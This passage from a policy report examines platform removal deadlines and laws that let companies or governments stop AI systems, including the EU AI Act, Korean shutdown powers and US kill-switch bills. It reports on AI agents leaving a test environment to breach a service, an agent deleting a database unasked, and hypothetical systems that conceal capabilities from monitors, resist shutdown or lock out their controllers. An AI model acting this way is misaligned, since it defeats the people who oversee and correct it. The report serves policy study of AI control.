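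The main objection is that the penalties reward removal whether or not the report is true. Suppose a lawful post is worth $5 to an American platform, and the platform believes a report has probability p of being valid. Looking only at its own money, it will remove the post when

p × expected penalty > (1 − p) × $5.

If the platform expected to pay $53,088 every time it wrongly kept a post, it would remove any post whose report had more than about a 1 in 10,600 chance of being valid. If it expected regulators to catch one violation in 1,000, the threshold would still be only about 9%. This calculation leaves out the loss to the person who posted the picture, because the platform does not bear it.

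A report can harm someone who has done nothing wrong. A jealous former partner, for example, could report an adult performer's lawful pictures and cut off part of the performer's income. Experience with copyright law suggests that bad reports would be common. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a large sample of automated copyright notices in 2016 and doubted the validity of nearly a third. The rate may be much lower for intimate images, because people who report them have different motives and mostly send requests by hand, but platforms have a similar incentive to comply without checking.

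Powerful people could also use removal rules against their critics. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the Take It Down Act himself, claiming that nobody was treated worse online. The law covers intimate images, so it gives him no right to have ordinary criticism removed, but a platform rushing to comply might still remove a crude satirical picture.

India's three-hour rule carries a greater political risk because the government can decide what is unlawful and issue the order that starts the deadline. The order may concern a protest or an accusation of corruption, and removing such content for even a few days can serve the government's purpose. A platform that thinks the order is mistaken has almost no time to go to court. Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* raises concerns about due process, free expression and whether platforms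 can comply.

Three hours is also very little time for a careful human decision. In the earlier queueing example, a reviewer who was idle a tenth of the time still left one case in twenty waiting for nearly three hours, which would use up almost all of the limit. Even a 48-hour limit can be hard to meet. According to The Next Web's *Musk's X commits to UK regulator on hate speech*, X promised Ofcom in May 2026 that it would review suspected hate and terrorist posts within 24 hours on average and assess at least 85% within 48 hours. If X handled intimate-image reports at that pace, up to 15% would miss the British limit, although they may be quicker to judge.

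Platforms could reduce both kinds of harm by hiding a reported intimate image at once and making the final decision later. The teacher would get protection within minutes, and the poster would get an explanation and a chance to reply before the site permanently deleted the image. But hiding a true political report during an election can do its damage in a day, so an official order to hide political content should need a judge's approval before it takes effect.

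To limit false reports, the EU requires platforms to suspend the handling of notices from people who often send plainly unfounded ones. This stops repeat offenders but not someone who files a false report over a single grudge. Requiring more evidence from everyone would catch some of those reports too, but genuine victims would have to prove who they are while the picture stays up.

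## Legal duties and government powers to stop AI systems

Removal deadlines apply to a picture that someone has already made. Laws about stopping the AI system itself are less common, and they deal with three separate matters:

- whether a company must be able to stop its system
- whether a person must be able to override an individual decision
- whether a government may order a stop.

A law can provide for reversing an AI system's decisions, switching the system off, or forcing its operator to switch it off, and it can provide for any one of these without the others. If a benefits office uses an AI assistant and refuses a claim, the claimant needs an official who can reverse the decision, and taking the assistant offline would not help. If the assistant is giving thousands of claimants the same wrong answer, reversing decisions one at a time is too slow, and someone has to be able to switch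 it off. If the company running it refuses, a court or public authority would need the power to compel it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and decisions about public benefits, as well as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 sets out what the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must enable human overseers to do.

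| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with suitable interface tools |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse |
| 14(3) | Oversight matches the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider either builds the measures in or specifies them for the customer to carry out |
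| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers can stay aware of automation bias |
| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system in a safe state |
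| 14(5) | At least two competent people separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it |

Clause 14(4)(d) covers overriding a decision, and 14(4)(e) covers stopping the system. Both concern what overseers can do, and neither sets a share of errors they must catch. Clause 14(4)(b) relies on overseers being aware of automation bias, although experiments suggest that awareness alone does little to reduce it. Only the two-person rule makes human confirmation compulsory, and EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from it.

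The Act does not define a safe state. An introductory passage, which guides interpretation but creates no duty of its own, says that a system should have built-in constraints it cannot override. This resembles the engineers' principle of keeping the stop mechanism outside the model.

The customer, whom the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system is risky even when used as instructed. Perez points out that the provider writes those instructions and that the deployer has no independent way to find such risks. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original developer may still be running the model but then owes the new provider only cooperation, information and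 technical access, so the duty to make the system stoppable can pass to a company less able to stop it.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the benefits office's assistant might not be covered. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, but the Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for such an assessment. A provider could argue that drafting a letter for a clerk to approve is preparatory. The clerk's mistake weakens that argument, because the false sentence in the draft decided the case.

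#### What European authorities can order

National regulators can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules, within at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. For general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, the European Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No public authority can use the stop function that Article 14 requires.

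These powers suit a faulty product that might otherwise stay on sale for years, but they are slow compared with the time available to intervene in most of the earlier examples. A provider generally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Perez adds that the Act sets the order in which companies and authorities must inform one another, but does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

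Someone harmed by a single decision has different rights. Under the AI Act, a person can ask the deployer to explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision and can complain to the regulator, which need only take the complaint into account. Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has given people a right to human intervention in some decisions that a machine makes alone. The benefits refusal would probably fall outside that right because a clerk approved it. Colorado will let people request human review of certain harmful automated decisions from January 2027, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

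### Korea's emergency shutdown

South Korea has had a legal provision for emergency shutdown since 2020. Under Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the science minister can publish a list of minimum protective measures, including an emergency shutdown function, and recommend that developers and providers adopt them. The head of any central government agency can then require a developer, provider or user to activate the shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". Whoever receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to.

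Officials can use this power before anyone has been hurt and without waiting for the company to admit a problem. However, the minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function. A company that never built one might argue that this is good cause for not complying with a lawful request to use it. The power is also spread so widely that nobody is clearly in charge. If an AI system began giving dangerous instructions to ambulance crews, the health, interior and science ministries could all act, but each might assume that another would.

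Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, doesn't close this gap. It requires companies to manage risks and respond to accidents, and after an investigation the science minister can order a company to end a violation. It mentions the older law's emergency shutdown only to fund research into how to build it.

### Seven binding requirements among forty instruments

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, treaties, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Perez counted an instrument as having a binding stop requirement if it let a public authority order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or required a system to be able to halt. Seven met this definition, including some not yet in force.

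| Instrument | What it can stop | Who acts, and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system in use, or the availability of a system or model | Overseers and deployers stop a system in use. Authorities can restrict its availability |
| Korea's informatization law | A running system or service | Companies or users, when an agency requires it to prevent imminent harm |
| Korea's AI law | A service that breaches safety duties | The science minister, after an investigation |
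| Vietnam's AI law | A running system | Developers and providers after a serious incident, or state agencies when necessary |
| China's generative AI rules (2023) | Illegal output, or a whole service | Providers, or regulators if a provider refuses to make corrections |
| China's rules on human-like AI (2026) | A service | Providers that discover a major security threat, or regulators |
| California's AI Transparency Act | One customer's use of a generator | The provider, within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed its ability to label output |

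Only the EU law, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system while it is running. The others provide for stopping a service or someone's use of it. California's rule is unusual because it links a stop to synthetic content, but the generator keeps running for every other customer. No instrument in force covers the chips, the electricity supply or the servers that run an agent.

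Seven of the forty instruments have a binding stop requirement, but that share understates how common such rules are, because thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, all dealing with users in distress. Without those, the share is seven in 27, or about a quarter. Perez also excludes general laws that happen to cover AI, such as vehicle codes, so California's powers over driverless cars do not count. Government agencies and courts still accounted for 99 of the 241 stops in Perez's incident study. Even with few laws written for the purpose, some officials can still act, though they may have to use a power designed for something else.

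### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no dedicated federal law on stopping AI systems. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' breach of Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced a bill to create one. Perez calls it the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

#### Who would have to comply

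A print of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days before the bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company only if the company runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

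A literal reading of the revenue test could exclude the newest models. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so its developer might not have to comply until 2027. The Department of Homeland Security could address this by treating successive models as one technology or by revising the definition. It would have to update the definition within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The computing threshold's coverage also depends on prices. If cloud prices fell by a fifth, a system that cost $120 million to develop would cost $96 million and no longer be covered, despite being just as capable.

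The bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to Rep. Lieu's office.

#### What companies would have to be able to do

Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to be able to:

- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

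The department would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for responding to a credible risk of a serious incident. These include slowing the model's output, cutting its computing power, disabling one capability, suspending the system, and moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Most of the interventions described in earlier sections are on this list, so "kill switch" is a misleading name for the bill. But the department could decide not to require these measures and issue rules that required only the four basic abilities.

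#### What would justify an order

Four kinds of event would count as a "covered incident" if they happened outside structured testing:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
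- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

The minimum harm threshold applies only to unintended conduct, and the definition of loss of control is broad enough to include minor events. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took a step nobody had asked for, and a lawyer could argue that it was pursuing an unintended goal. If so, one startup's 30-hour outage could count as a federal incident, while nine deaths from bad medical advice might not.

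The breach that preceded the bill might not count either. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The department could reasonably argue that the exemption for red-teaming, or adversarial testing, does not apply, because the bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, and the requirement that a company offer the system to others would still be an obstacle.

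#### Orders, appeals and fines

A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. The homeland security secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that an incident had occurred. The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's parameters and operating records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other technical checks. Perez finds no duty in the EU's law to confirm a stop.

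The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider, but would have to keep obeying it in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill doesn't say whether the court could suspend the order during its review.

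Ordinary violations could bring fines of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so the maximum emergency fine would far exceed what it gained by refusing to comply. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would earn about $137 million a day, nearly seven times that fine. The bill would also let the attorney general seek a court order, which might matter more to a company that size.

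### A false medical answer and a fake video

Suppose a chatbot covered by the bill tells thousands of people that a common heart medicine is safe to take with a herbal supplement, but the combination is toxic and kills one person every four days. Because the chatbot has not resisted a shutdown or hidden anything from its monitors, the secretary would probably have to rely on the provision about unintended conduct.

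The tenth death would come on day 40. Even if the company recognised the pattern that day, it could take until day 55 to report it, and three more people would have died by then. In practice the company would take much longer to recognise the pattern, because doctors recording a death from heart failure would rarely know what a chatbot had told the patient. If the developer had instructed the model never to give advice on drug combinations, a lawyer might argue for an earlier order, since the bill mentions systems that defy instructions in "high-stakes" settings. But the bill treats such defiance as an example of pursuing an unintended goal, and it is hard to describe a mistaken answer as the pursuit of a goal.

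Korea's provision suits this case better, because an agency head could act on the first good evidence that lives were in imminent danger. Under the US bill, the company could still choose to disable medical answers at any time. The bill's main benefit here would be to ensure that the company was able to do so.

The bill would do even less about a fake video of a burst dam. The generator produced exactly what the user wanted, so it is doubtful that the system's conduct was unintended. The developer could say that it never meant its product to produce videos of fake emergencies, but the secretary would still have to link the video to ten deaths or $100 million in damage. An order would then stop the generator but not the copies already circulating. Suspending the user's account would be more proportionate and prevent that user from making a second video with the same service.

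The bill's sponsors were mainly worried about systems that escape control, and the bill allows action against those systems before anyone dies. Lawmakers who want to address widespread false answers would need a different trigger, such as credible evidence that a system is repeatedly giving advice likely to kill.

### California's three approaches

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement, SB 1047, two years before the House bill. It would have obliged developers of the most expensive models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of training, the model itself and every modified version under their control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a shutdown capability, which the House bill does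 not expressly require.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be as dangerous, and that this might give the public a false sense of security. The same objection applies to the House bill's thresholds, because a small model that gives wrong doses in a hospital can kill more people than a large one that writes advertisements.

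A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on incident reporting instead. Developers of the most advanced models must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, compared with 15 days under the House bill. But Perez notes that SB 53 doesn't specify what the recipient should do with the report or give it any power to stop the model. The recipient might therefore have to persuade the company to switch off a dangerous system.

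A narrower California proposal, the PAUSE Act, would have applied to individual conversations. If a user of a companion chatbot gave two credible signs of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop responding until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. That bill did not become law either. Its trigger was much closer to the harm than a count of deaths, but the chatbot's silence might have been hard on a user in distress.

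In September 2026 Newsom returned to the idea with an executive order to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of an AI kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues link to the order, among other proposals, in their advice to policymakers, published in November. They recommend weighing the technical and political feasibility of each kind of stop and choosing the least disruptive one that would end the incident. SB 1047 required only the broadest stop, while SB 53 would help officials locate a problem but gives them no way to end it. The House bill comes closest to this advice because it lists narrow measures as well as broad ones. But officials could use it to give orders only to the company offering the AI system, not to an internet carrier or data centre whose help might be needed.

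### Other bills in Congress and a refusal in Britain

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler rule in the AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared an open-ended requirement would reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

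The objection blocked the shortcut but did not formally defeat the bill, whose prospects were already poor. The day before, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators did not expect it or two other AI bills to advance. Paul's worry about scope is partly justified. A switch for a tool that checks prescriptions could be useful, but a hospital would need a replacement for the tool before anyone used the switch.

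In the House, Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, has introduced a separate kill switch bill. Lieu's bill was with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, and Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. None of the three bills had become law by the end of November.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in areas that include incident reporting, the subject of SB 53. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline on 19 November that would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal rules do. Lieu also opposes preventing states from going beyond federal standards.

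Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, including an amendment on shutting down data centres. The title quotes a practical objection that a British switch would not protect the country from systems built in the United States. British users get many of their AI services from abroad, and closing a data centre in Britain would not stop a model running in Virginia.

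The objection is weaker for a system that is running in Britain. An order to the data centre could stop an open-weight model, or an agent whose developer refused to cooperate. Perez found no AI instrument in force that covers the data-centre level. But such an order might also cut off service to every other customer in the building, so the power would need strict limits. Its value would depend on how many dangerous systems ran on British hardware.

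### Whether governments should have the power

Governments already use whatever law is available to stop AI systems. The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 relied on export controls, which is why it was based on users' nationality and not on the fault. A dedicated law could have specified who decides, what evidence they need and how the company can appeal. Anthropic contested the order but accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It wanted the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

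Existing law may also fail when a company cannot or will not act. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if an AI system escaped control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. They would probably have to go to court. A judge could settle a dispute about whether the company had lost control, but is unlikely to do so within minutes or hours, which may be all the time there is if the agent moves fast. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide, when it is just as uncertain whether the decision could be carried out.

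Opponents doubt that a switch would help at all. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, Washington Examiner, 2026) describes a rogue system that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its controllers out. A switch that depended on those passwords would be useless, which is a reason to place controls outside the system's reach. Most incidents that people might want to stop are also much less extreme.

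#### Misuse

A government could use the power to shut down AI systems to threaten a company that had criticised it, or to silence a chatbot whose answers about an election it disliked. Under the House bill, the secretary would have to find that a covered incident had occurred, but the phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended" by the developer is vague enough to interpret broadly. The secretary would also decide the first appeal. Companies' unpublished submissions would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might never see the evidence. Congress would receive a report, but the bill sets no deadline for it.

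Criminals or a hostile state could also misuse a shutdown mechanism. Perez warns that someone could take over a system that obeys any plausible command, and so proposes that every stop order carry proof of who issued it and that they had the authority to do so. Those checks take time, but people can set them up before an emergency.

#### Collateral damage

One model can serve hospitals, banks and software companies, so shutting it down over a single fault would interrupt them all. The House bill would require the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing its general rules. When issuing an order, however, the secretary would only have to keep the response proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. A severe incident could justify a full shutdown even if the shutdown would do more harm than the incident. Adding the harm from a shutdown to that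 test would take only a small change to the text.

#### Weak evidence

Officials would depend heavily on the company for evidence, because it holds the logs and understands the model best. Aircraft and railway regulators also rely on companies' knowledge, but they can check what companies tell them through compulsory incident reports and independent investigators. Perez finds no equivalent in AI law. The House bill would let the department demand documents and testimony, but this would be more useful for an investigation than for an official who has to decide within hours.

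The bill allows a shutdown order only after an incident has occurred. This makes a mistaken shutdown less likely, but it also prevents the government from acting on a credible warning of the first ten deaths. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for ending one. Perez would allow orders when they are necessary to avert serious and imminent harm, but would require written reasons, a prompt review and an early expiry date. Perez's approach is better, provided that an independent judge examines the evidence for any long shutdown.

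#### Limited reach abroad

An American order would bind American companies, but an agent may be able to move to rented computers in another country. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it could run in more places, and those places are smaller and harder to detect. A foreign host might cooperate, refuse, or take days to respond.

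Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that register web addresses worked together voluntarily to contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading between computers in November 2008. One participant, whom Perez quotes, said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The group had months to negotiate, but an AI agent that can copy itself in minutes would leave no time for that. Governments would therefore need to agree beforehand whose orders a foreign data centre should obey and how its staff can tell that an order is genuine.
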